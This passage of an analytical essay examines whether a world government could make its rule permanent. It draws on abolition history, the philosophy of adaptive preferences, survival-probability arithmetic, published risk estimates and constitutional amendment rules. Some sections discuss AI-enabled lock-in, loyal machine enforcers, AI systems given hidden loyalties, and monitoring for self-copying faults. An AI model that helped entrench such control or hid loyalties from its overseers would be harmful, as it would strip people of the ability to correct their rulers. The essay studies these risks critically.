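Williams says that to end a moral catastrophe, people must recognise it and then be able to change course. He thinks that a despotic government whose only aim is to stay in power could not restructure itself in response to a moral discovery. That seems too strong, since Tsar Alexander II freed about 23 million serfs by decree in 1861. Williams uses the Corwin Amendment as a warning. The United States Congress passed it that same year to try to avert civil war, and if the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished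 slavery. An autocrat can move faster than a legislature with many slaveholders in it. But Alexander acted after losing the Crimean War, and he told his nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to abolish it from below. A ruler with no foreign enemies and no fear of revolt would have to be persuaded by argument alone.

### How slavery became a wrong that people acted on

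Whether argument alone is enough depends partly on how slavery ended. MacAskill's view that abolition might easily not have happened draws on Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006). Brown, a historian, points out that many eighteenth-century Britons disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. He argues that the American Revolution turned this dislike into organised opposition. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain lost, opposing the slave trade became a way to restore the nation's reputation. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, the planters of Virginia and Jamaica could have defended slavery together and might have won.

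Other historians see abolition as less accidental. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once its sugar colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it. A better argument against Brown is that opposition to slavery also appeared elsewhere. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves by force in the 1790s. Yet Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802, and the Netherlands, a rich and fairly liberal country with no large abolitionist movement, kept it in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

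Given this evidence, it is easy to imagine slavery being abolished later than it was, but harder to imagine it never being abolished. MacAskill claims more broadly that values are malleable early on and rigid later, like cooling glass. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this claim contentious, along with his assumption that society is still fairly malleable. Slavery doesn't fit the pattern very well, since it had been normal for thousands of years before people turned against it within about a century.

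The conditions that made abolition possible matter more for a singleton than the exact odds. British abolitionists could speak freely, and in 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. Victims could testify and organise. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a bestselling account of his enslavement in 1789, and a huge slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery couldn't last. Courts sometimes helped, as when Lord Mansfield ruled in 1772 that James Somerset's master could not force him out of England to be sold. Foreign pressure succeeded in places where local opinion had not. Brazil effectively ended its slave trade in 1850, after the Royal Navy began seizing slave ships in Brazilian ports.

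Slavery persisted where slaveholders could remove these conditions. Southern states in America banned abolitionist writing, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that black Americans could not be citizens. It took an army from outside the South to free the slaves. The moral change also did not last everywhere. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work, after silencing those who might have objected.

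A world ruler could shut down the same channels more thoroughly. Even if he did so only to protect himself from criticism, he might also preserve injustices he had never noticed.

### Subjects designed to approve

Rulers who could design their subjects to approve of them would have no complaints to silence. MacAskill therefore thinks the usual picture of a dystopia, in which people secretly hate the regime, is misleading for the distant future. Such rulers would face no threat and would carry out hardly any repression in Davenport's sense.

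If the rulers changed existing people in this way, the change itself would violate those people's rights, however contented they were afterwards. Beings who had never held any other view are a harder case. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem, adaptive preferences, in which people form preferences to fit the poor options they have.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox holds this new preference only because the grapes are out of reach, so it is a poor guide to his welfare. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. One way to test whether a preference is adaptive in his sense is to offer the grapes and see whether the fox still refuses. Under this test, the preferences of designed subjects would not count as adaptive. They would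 turn down the vote if offered it, because their refusal came from their makers' design and not from disappointment.

Martha Nussbaum relies less on what people say they want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes women in rural Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished but didn't think of themselves that way until they learned about nutrition from a government programme. Nussbaum holds that everyone is entitled to a set of basic capabilities, including bodily health, education and political participation, whether or not they ask for them. On this view the designed subjects are wronged if they have no say in government, even if they are delighted with how they are governed. Her list comes from reflection on human lives, though, so it may not suit beings with very different needs, such as AI systems.

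Serene Khader worries about the opposite mistake, in which outsiders dismiss poor women's choices as brainwashing. She argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that many such women know their options are bad and are making the best bargain available. She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it developed under bad conditions, and we have reason to think the person would revise it on reflection under better conditions. The last requirement protects people from meddling. Oddly, it also means that the more firmly a ruler fixed the approval of designed subjects, the less their preferences would count as a problem.

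Khader wrote about development work, where nobody has that kind of control, but willingness to change one's mind is the wrong test when somebody else decided how willing one would be. The agreement seems objectionable because the ruler decided both its terms and whether people would accept them. A court would not enforce a contract that one party had hypnotised the other into signing, even if the victim was still under hypnosis and happy with the terms.

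One reply to this is that a child who grows up to share her parents' religion didn't choose her starting point either, and that a designed being might have no other life to compare with its own, because a different design would have made a different being. If its life is good, it is hard to say how it has been harmed. This reply works better for contented citizens with no vote than for contented people who are hungry or in pain, and a ruler who could produce the first could produce the second. Parents also usually leave their children able to doubt, and they don't usually have children in order to be obeyed forever.

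Abolitionists could sell Equiano's book about his enslavement because he objected to being a slave. If a population approved of everything its rulers did, nobody would write such a book, and if a later ruler began to wonder whether he was wronging his subjects, they would all tell him he was not.

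## How short-term control could turn permanent, and what could still end it

Ageless rulers, loyal machines and subjects designed to approve of its rule would all take time to develop, so a new singleton would begin like any other government, with officials who might desert it and leaders who might die. To become permanent, it would have to survive its early years and use them to remove the remaining threats to its power.

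### How far the hazard rate has to fall

If an order has the same hazard rate h every year, the chance that it survives for T years is

exp(−hT).

With a constant 1 per cent annual risk of ending, the order has an even chance of lasting 69 years, about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand, and effectively no chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to be below 7 in 10 million. Monarchies, the most durable of the post-war autocracies, ended at a rate of about 2 per cent a year, nearly 30,000 times higher.

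The hazard rate can change over time, though. The chance of surviving to a given year is exp(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly hazard rates up to then. If the rates fall fast enough, H stays below a fixed limit, and the order has a nonzero chance of lasting forever. If H grows without limit, however slowly, the order will eventually end.

Nobody knows what the hazard rate of a new kind of order would be, and an average of the possible rates can greatly understate its chance of lasting. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a world government is of an ordinary kind, with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, and a 10 per cent chance that it is practically indestructible. Its chance of lasting a million years is then 10 per cent, even though its average hazard rate of 0.9 per cent a year suggests it would end within a few centuries. If it still exists after 500 years, an observer should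 be about 94 per cent sure that it is the indestructible kind.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish these two sorts of uncertainty in *AGI and Lock-in*. They call an institution very stable if an observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations would expect it to last. Someone who knows much less can be 10 or 50 per cent confident that an institution is stable in this sense. We can learn a lot from past governments about how likely an ordinary government is to fall in a given period, but very little about whether an indestructible one is possible.

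### Lock-in escape velocity

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes how a regime might turn temporary control into permanent control. In his example, the leaders of a new world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that time they develop the means to stay for another 20, and during those 20 they secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after "longevity escape velocity", the idea that medicine might one day add more than a year to people's remaining lives every year. A regime could begin this process without any of the technology it would eventually need, so the point of no return might come well before that technology existed. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach lock-in escape velocity.

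Whether the process leads to permanence depends on how the chance of failure changes from one period to the next. Suppose it is 5 per cent in the first 10 years and 5 per cent in every later period, although each is twice as long as the one before. The chance of getting through n periods is 0.95ⁿ. Seventeen periods take

10 × (2¹⁷ − 1) ≈ 1.3 million years,

and the regime has a 42 per cent chance of surviving them all. A steady 5 per cent may sound unambitious, but it means that the yearly hazard rate must fall from about 1 in 200 to less than 1 in 10 million. Even so, 0.95ⁿ tends to zero, so this regime is certain to end eventually. If the 5 per cent halves each time instead, the failure chances of all the periods add up to only 10 per cent, and the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

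A regime can survive for ever only if its chances of failure in each successive period add up to a finite number. Even if the chances keep shrinking, their sum may not be finite. For example, if the chance is 5 per cent in the first period, one half of 5 per cent in the second, one third of 5 per cent in the third and so on, the regime will eventually fail, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

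| Chance of failure in each period | Survives 1.3 million years | Survives 1.4 trillion years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the number of the period | 84% | 81% | 0% |
| 5%, halving every time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In theory, the regime in the middle row would eventually end, but 1.4 trillion years is about a hundred times the present age of the universe. For the people living under it, the difference from the last row would hardly matter.

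All of this requires every danger to keep shrinking. If the regime can't reduce one of them below a one-in-a-million chance per year, that danger alone creates a 48 per cent chance of failure over 650,000 years. The rulers would also have little experience to go on, because each period is longer than the regime's entire history up to then.

Stalin did something similar on a small scale when he made himself secure against his own inner circle, and it worked until he died.

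### Why rulers would keep going

Rulers could gain permanent control without setting out to rule for a million years. MacAskill suggests that someone who had secured power for a short time would have reason to extend it a little longer, since power helps him protect whatever he values. Stopping might even seem reckless to a liberal government that feared a later fascist takeover, or to a fascist government that feared losing to liberals or communists. As a group became more secure, it might go from only making sure it stayed in power to making particular laws permanent.

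Proceeding gradually also makes lasting control easier to establish. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a dominant group wouldn't have to pay for everything or have all the technology at the start, or even know what it wanted to preserve. If it was unsure of its values, it could first make society stable in other ways, then settle on its values over several centuries.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest a more ordinary motive. If AI made technology and politics change many times faster, a leader could see a century's worth of upheaval in a few years. Someone who only wanted to die peacefully in office might then need institutions stable enough to have lasted for centuries at the old pace of change, such as a central body to enforce treaties and constant checks on important AI systems. Once these were in place, making them last much longer might take little extra effort, though Finnveden,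 Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that other difficulties could grow instead.

Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay that something will be locked in eventually, even if most leaders resist the temptation, and *AGI and Lock-in* contains a version of the same argument. Each year, an open society might become locked in, after which it can't become open again. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, lock-in has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a thousand years and is almost certain within ten thousand. The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because people could reduce the yearly chance by setting up lasting protections, though these would be a mild form of lock-in themselves. The argument also doesn't establish what kind of society would be locked in, since a democracy with permanent human rights would count just as much as a tyranny.

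### Threats from inside

The ruler could end the order by changing his mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that there might be almost nobody who wants to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. If so, many rulers would keep the ability to change it. Over long periods, even a small chance that they would do so adds up. If an ageless ruler had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of deciding to free his subjects, he would have an even chance of doing so within about 6,900 years. But the yearly chance might shrink as he got used to his opinions. A group that settled on its values over centuries, for example, would become less and less likely to move far from them.

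If several people rule together, a more familiar danger is that they will quarrel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people with different values might avoid this by jointly designing an AI system to pursue a compromise between them, and giving it the weapons to enforce that compromise. They wouldn't have to trust each other to keep promises, but they would have to trust the AI, and each would worry that one of the others had given it a hidden loyalty. They would also have to build it before any of them was strong enough to do without a compromise. The arrangement wouldn't help anyone whose interests the compromise left out.

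Subjects who could not overthrow the world power might still try to wreck it, which would mean causing damage all over the world at once. Preventing that might take extensive surveillance, but *AGI and Lock-in* notes that any civilisation threatened by weapons capable of such damage would have to guard against them, whatever its politics. This makes it harder to tell a prudent government from one entrenching itself, because both would need many of the same powers.

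A fault could also start spreading without anyone designing it, as biological viruses did. Viruses evolve because their genes are sometimes miscopied, but error correction could make such mistakes extremely rare in software. Machines that had learned different things in different places would still differ slightly, so supervisors would have to watch for any fault that seemed to be copying itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think their case against disruption is solid, but they are unsure about deliberate hacking.

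### New technology, until there is none left

Inventions have often upset settled societies. Farming brought many people together and favoured hierarchies over the more equal arrangements of small bands. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Even a ruler who had dealt with every existing threat could face a new one from an invention that nobody had foreseen.

This danger would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point when all major technologies have been invented. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. He expects upheavals to become less frequent even before maturity, as fewer inventions remain. Better forecasting by AI would also help rulers avoid many of the mistakes that led earlier rulers to lose power.

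Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant group could be secure long before technological maturity. New technologies have changed which values prevailed when rival groups were matched closely enough for a small advantage to decide the result. They find it implausible that any invention would let a powerless faction overcome a group that already controlled as many loyal AI systems as it wanted. That group would probably have made the discovery first, since it would employ nearly all the researchers. The argument is weaker for inventions that favour no faction but make large organisations hard to run, such as a cheap way to disable any computer.

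It is also hard to see how anyone could know that maturity had arrived. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that scientists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of physics. Within two years, physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity. A biologist commenting on *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* thinks that nothing still to come in his field could transform it as much as the theory of evolution did. He admits that someone in the year 1000 might have made a similar claim and been wrong, but points out that such a claim could still be true one day.

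A nervous ruler could ban research instead of waiting until there was nothing left to discover. He would then have only existing technology, which might not be good enough to leave the Earth. Scientists expect the ageing Sun to kill all plants and animals here in one to two billion years.

### Disasters, distance and aliens

*AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. A singleton facing that same constant risk would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. But the estimate is for humans, who depend on crops. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because the dust they throw up can block sunlight for years. Machines with nuclear power or large stores of energy could keep running without sunlight, and no ordinary epidemic would affect them.

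The people they ruled might not survive. A ruler could store enough food for everyone, but might not bother if he no longer needed his subjects. If the disaster killed them, their oppression would end, but the order would remain.

Space settlement would protect an order from anything that happened to one planet, but distance would make it hard for settlements to communicate. An order that only needed to outlive the Earth could occupy a few nearby stars, where messages would arrive within several years. A message across the Milky Way takes about 100,000 years, too long for headquarters to correct a distant settlement that had started to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest sending every expedition out with the same carefully preserved values and a fixed procedure for settling differences when two branches meet again.

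With so many settlements, even a small chance of each one breaking away adds up. If each of 1,000 settlements had a 99.9 per cent chance of staying faithful for a million years, and they failed independently, the chance that all of them would stay faithful is 37 per cent. A single breakaway would give the order the outside rival it had lacked, but that might not help people still living under the order. If star systems are easy to defend, the breakaway settlement could free itself but nobody else.

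*AGI and Lock-in* treats alien civilisations as the most serious threat over the very long run, because they might be stronger than the singleton when the two first met. The singleton could survive the meeting if occupied territory was impossible to invade. Otherwise, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can't say what would happen. They think the first meeting is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. A singleton that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet another alien civilisation, and would last until it ran out of usable energy.

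An alien conquest might not free anyone either, since the conquerors could be worse than the old rulers.

Leaving aliens aside, the three think it more likely than not that someone could build a society that stayed stable for a trillion years. They put at least a 20 per cent probability on this being feasible, but say very little about how likely anyone is to do it.

### The sceptics

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the first steps of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 reply to *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He says much of MacAskill's book treats AI's immortality as if it led to both fixed values and world domination, and argues that it leads to neither. Biologists until recently considered individual bacteria immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change a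 great deal. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots", meaning that programs stop working because everything around them has changed.

These are good reasons to doubt that immortality is enough, but they are less convincing against the methods described in *AGI and Lock-in*. Companies and nations change largely because new people take them over, and they can't bring back their founders to check whether they have drifted. Old software often runs perfectly on a copy of the machine it was written for. Still, software rot resembles the problem of a constitution that stays the same while the world it refers to changes. An order could avoid this problem by preventing the world from changing, but it would have to give up new technology.

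Hanson also objects that only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to explaining how a single power could impose fixed values everywhere forever. In that scenario, known as "foom", one AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind, and Hanson has long doubted that this will happen. Davidson's work on coups and on one country outgrowing the others has since described routes that don't require a single runaway AI. Nobody has shown that any of these routes would succeed, though, so Hanson's doubt still has some force. He also expects aliens to arrive in roughly a billion years, so he says that "forever just isn't at issue". Tyranny that ended then would not be literally permanent, but a billion years of it would still be a catastrophe.

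Hanson is more worried that people will cause lock-in while trying to prevent it. MacAskill wants rules to stop one country or culture from crowding out the rest. Hanson replies that a central body strong enough to enforce those rules could itself lock in everyone's values.

In a Crooked Timber post, the philosopher Eric Schliesser calls MacAskill's "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious and complains that MacAskill offers no way to measure how malleable a society is. MacAskill also describes today's global culture as rather uniform, which is odd if the present is unusually open. MacAskill's main example of openness is ancient China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucians, Daoists and others competed for influence. Schliesser notes that historians also call this the Warring States period. In his view, ideas flourished partly because no empire existed to suppress them, so anyone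 who values diversity should study the institutions that preserve it. He thinks MacAskill neglects these institutions and gives technology too much of the credit or blame. Writing, for example, made it possible to record far more ideas without favouring any one of them.

The end of that period partly supports both men, because conquest ended the openness quickly but did not make the conqueror's rule last. The state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC, and its king took the title of First Emperor and announced that his successors would be numbered down to the ten-thousandth generation. He had books burned and standardised the script. He died in 210 BC, and within four years rebels had destroyed his dynasty.

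*AGI and Lock-in* says that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Schliesser also criticizes this condition, calling it a utopian assumption of near world peace. However, the argument doesn't require agreement, because a conqueror who gained the same dominance could also set up such an institution. The conqueror would have to defeat or outgrow countries with nuclear weapons, and it is unclear how likely that is.

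His last complaint is about MacAskill's use of long-range economics. MacAskill's case that progress will slow down relies partly on a model by the economist Chad Jones, which links the flow of new ideas to population size. Jones says that his results are not a forecast. Small errors in such a model grow over time, so it is of little use for predicting when, if ever, invention will stop.

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky lists things that have kept societies changing, including death, new generations, natural events and governments' limited control over what happens. He thinks advanced technology could greatly reduce all of these. He is less sure that his argument holds for competition between societies, because governments with advanced technology could still attack one another. He gives three reasons this competition might stop anyway: one society could get so far ahead that it had no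 rivals, the great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could turn out to be easy to defend.

Even if competition continues, Karnofsky isn't sure the future would stay open. Competition might reward the same qualities everywhere, filling the galaxy with ambitious beings who do little except struggle for resources. Such a world could have permanent poverty even without a ruler causing it, and perhaps only a singleton could prevent that outcome. He also describes a truly dynamic future, which people might have to protect deliberately. He writes that he is "far from confident in the thinking here".

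Most of these objections are much stronger reasons to doubt that a singleton will form than to expect one to fall after it has replaced its human supporters with machines it can trust.

### What the published estimates mean

In the best-known estimate, Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide for people choosing careers, quotes his estimates under other assumptions.

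| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The screening figures presumably differ because a government could select for obedience. The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, so nearly all of Caplan's worry depends on countries merging or conquering one another. Since he gives lasting tyranny a 25 per cent chance under a single world country and a 5 per cent chance overall, he can't have thought a single country more than 20 per cent likely. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he says the estimate involved "complexity and guesswork", and that anyone it makes afraid for their own future is taking him too seriously.

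80,000 Hours gets a much lower figure by multiplying three guesses about roughly the next century. It puts a 25 per cent chance on technology making permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance on some leader or group then trying to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance on the attempt succeeding:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3 per cent.

The second guess looks low, given how many rulers have tried to hold on to power with much poorer tools. Raising it to 90 per cent makes the total 1.1 per cent. The third guess is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so the total shouldn't be treated as a reason not to resist.

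If Caplan's 5 per cent were spread evenly over ten centuries, it would come to about 0.5 per cent per century, which is close to 80,000 Hours' 0.3 per cent. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Caplan requires a regime to last only a thousand years, whereas 80,000 Hours has in mind many thousands and expects most of the danger to come from AI. In a newer 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar calls the concentration of power through AI "among the most pressing issues in the world". She is writing about a broader problem, so this doesn't show that the 0.3 per cent estimate has gone up.

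In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects about a third of our uncertainty about how good the future will be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He measures this uncertainty by variance, which is how widely the possible outcomes are spread.

Suppose the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with equal chances. The variance would fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the matter completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. It would also fall by a third if events were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in either direction. The figure therefore fits two very different predictions about lock-in. It covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and it isn't an estimate of the chance of a tyranny.

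A survey of 272 specialists produced a higher estimate, but for a much milder event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues let the specialists see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. Those who rated the centralisation of power by AI gave it, on average, an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, or 11 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and the harm did not have to be permanent. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against how often such harm occurs.

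None of the other estimates can be checked against past outcomes either. A forecaster who says there is a 30 per cent chance of rain can compare a year of such forecasts with the weather. There has never been a singleton, so nobody can count how many turned out badly or how long they lasted, and nobody alive will see whether a thousand-year prediction comes true. Readers with different expectations can still use Caplan's conditional figures to adjust his overall estimate. Someone who accepts his estimate of the risk under a world government, but thinks it 60 per cent likely that all countries will merge, should raise the overall figure from 5 per cent to at least 15.

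## Whether a singleton could be built to correct its mistakes

Caplan's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny under a single world country is an average over every kind of world government. A world republic whose citizens could vote to dissolve it would presumably be safer than an empire with an army of machines. If only some designs make mistakes permanent, people might be able to get the benefits of a singleton and still correct it.

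### The case for a strong world authority

In his original note, Bostrom puts arms races first among the problems a singleton could solve. Arms races are expensive even if they never lead to war, and with powerful enough weapons they could cause extinction. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues more generally that some invention may leave people with a choice between a powerful world authority and disaster.

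Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and once someone has drawn it, nobody can put it back. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. If only one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the penalty, a world of 8 billion would contain 8,000 such people.

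The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. Today's world is in that condition because police can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would welcome mass destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

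Different black balls would call for different remedies. Bostrom imagines a state that stops people from making a bomb out of glass and metal by requiring everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and using software to alert officials to suspicious activity. If a weapon rewarded whichever country struck first, surveillance at home would do little, and some world body would have to be able to disarm every country. A disease that one person could engineer might require both remedies, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens would put everyone else in danger.

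If governments wait for the danger to appear, they might act too late. The superpowers spent decades negotiating over nuclear weapons, which everyone could see were dangerous, and achieved only limited disarmament. If a blogger posted a simple recipe for mass destruction, governments might have only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off.

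A world government might not end large-scale violence, though. One reader of *Singleton*, a post on LessWrong, argues that conflicts between states would become conflicts between groups inside one state, such as wars of secession. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Caplan's reply

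Bostrom calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because everyone's freedom would depend on nobody ever switching it on. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

Caplan takes a much firmer view in a 2008 Econlib post, where he quotes his own chapter on totalitarianism. The chapter argues that people underrate moderation and inaction, noting that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while those that waged total war on it often starved. He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom will become the excuse for a world government, and that unification may be "the greater threat".

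This is a good argument against panic, but poverty is a poor comparison for a black ball. A country that neglects poverty can see the results and change its policy, whereas neither the collapse of civilisation nor permanent tyranny would allow a second attempt. Because both outcomes are irreversible, neither side can settle the question by appealing to caution.

Many global dangers call for much less than a world state. One of Caplan's readers points out that the people who watch for asteroids want only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers. Bostrom himself suggests using background checks in some biological laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He warns that such measures cover only some possible black balls.

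*Singleton* compares the risk of permanent tyranny with the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe. Suppose that the two outcomes would be about equally bad, and that unification would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points. Suppose also that a world government that kept secrets would have a 12 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and a fully transparent one a 5 per cent chance. Unification would then be worthwhile only if the government were transparent. If the two chances were 30 and 15 per cent, unification would be a mistake either way, so the post advises researchers not to spend time arguing about features such as transparency. That advice makes sense only if people are free to refuse a singleton. If one country was going to outgrow or conquer the rest anyway, lowering the risk of tyranny from 30 to 15 per cent would be an enormous gain.

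### Going bad and recovering

Both arguments concentrate on how likely a world government is to go bad, but its chance of recovering matters too. Suppose that a decent world government has a probability *a* of turning tyrannical in any year, and that a tyrannical one has a probability *b* of becoming decent again. Over a very long period, the world will be under tyranny for a fraction

a / (a + b)

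of the time, and each tyranny will last 1/b years on average.

| Yearly chance of going bad | Yearly chance of recovering | Long-run share of time under tyranny | Average length of a tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 20 years |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 20 years |
| 0.01% | 0% | 100% | Forever |

The government in the last row is a hundred times less likely to become a tyranny in a given year than the one in the first row. Its chance of becoming one within a century is only 1 per cent, so it is much better over that period. But it is much worse over a million years, because it will almost certainly become a tyranny at some point and can never recover. A design that prevents failure by making the government harder to change may therefore look safe to the people who adopt it and still be disastrous in the long run.

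### Stable against everything except approved change

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a compromise in which an institution is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It would put down coups and stop its machines' goals from drifting, but still change its laws when voters asked. The three think some stability of this kind may be necessary to keep bad values from ever taking hold, but acknowledge that building it might take some of the same methods a tyrant would use to lock in his own values.

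A singleton could be built to correct its mistakes, since its highest authority could be the whole electorate. It would become irreversible if officials gained control of whatever was supposed to correct them.

Voting corrects a government only if the government doesn't control the voters. A ruler who could design his citizens, or supply them with AI companions that could talk them into anything, would win every election even if the votes were counted honestly. Voting also doesn't help a minority if the majority approves of its mistreatment. If a tenth of humanity had no rights, the other nine-tenths could keep voting to deny them rights.

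Moral reflection might help that minority, but someone has to decide who reflects, on what evidence, and when they have finished. If the ruler chooses these people, they will probably reach conclusions he likes. An institution that could be changed in several independent ways would be harder to capture. For example, either a popular vote or a court that the government didn't appoint might be able to restore a right, while removing one might take both.

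### The rule for changing the rules

Any singleton designed to correct its mistakes needs a rule for how it may be changed, and that rule needs protection. Without that protection, the first party to win an election could abolish elections. But if nobody can change the rule, any mistake in it is permanent.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that a constitution's amendment clause can't be used to amend itself. Suppose the clause permits changes to the constitution only by procedure P. Parliament follows P and replaces the clause with one that permits changes only by procedure Q. The new clause is valid only because the old one authorised it. But the old clause allowed no procedure except P, so if the new clause is true, the old one is false. Ross thought no valid argument could have a conclusion that contradicts its premises.

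His own country, Denmark, had recently done what puzzled him. Under its old constitution, an amendment needed votes from 45 per cent of the whole electorate. In 1939 one failed with 44.5 per cent, although 92 per cent of those who voted supported it. In 1953 a new constitution passed under the same rule with 45.8 per cent, and it lowered the threshold to 40 per cent.

Ross's solution was that the written rule depends on an unwritten one. The unwritten rule requires people to obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. No legal procedure can change this unwritten rule. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the puzzle more simply, by pointing out that the old and new clauses apply at different times, so they don't conflict.

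In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber accepts that using an amendment clause to amend itself involves a contradiction, but he doesn't think this makes it unlawful. He argues that a legal system rests on what people accept as law, and that people accept such amendments all the time. His answer works well for human societies, but it would be less comforting if machines enforced the constitution. Amendments would then depend on the machines accepting them, and whoever trained the machines would have decided in advance what they would accept.

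Under Article V of the United States Constitution, three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment. Thirteen of the fifty can therefore block one, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population. Until 1808, Article V also barred amendments to the clause that protected the slave trade, and it still forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. But it doesn't expressly forbid amendments to Article V itself. Some lawyers think that Americans could therefore repeal the protection for the Senate with one amendment and then change the Senate with another. Others think this would defeat the purpose of the protection.

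In March 1933, a two-thirds majority of the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, adopted in 1949, therefore forbids amendments that affect certain principles, among them human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. The article doesn't list itself among the things it protects, although most German lawyers think it must be protected too. The Basic Law can also be replaced, because under Article 146 it will cease to apply if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

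Judges decide what a constitution's unamendable clauses mean, so whoever controls the judges can disable those clauses. Honduras's constitution limited presidents to one term and declared the limit unamendable. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the limit aside, and the president won a second term two years later. In December 2024 the German parliament wrote the Constitutional Court's basic structure and its judges' twelve-year terms into the constitution, the Basic Law, to make the court harder for a future government to capture.

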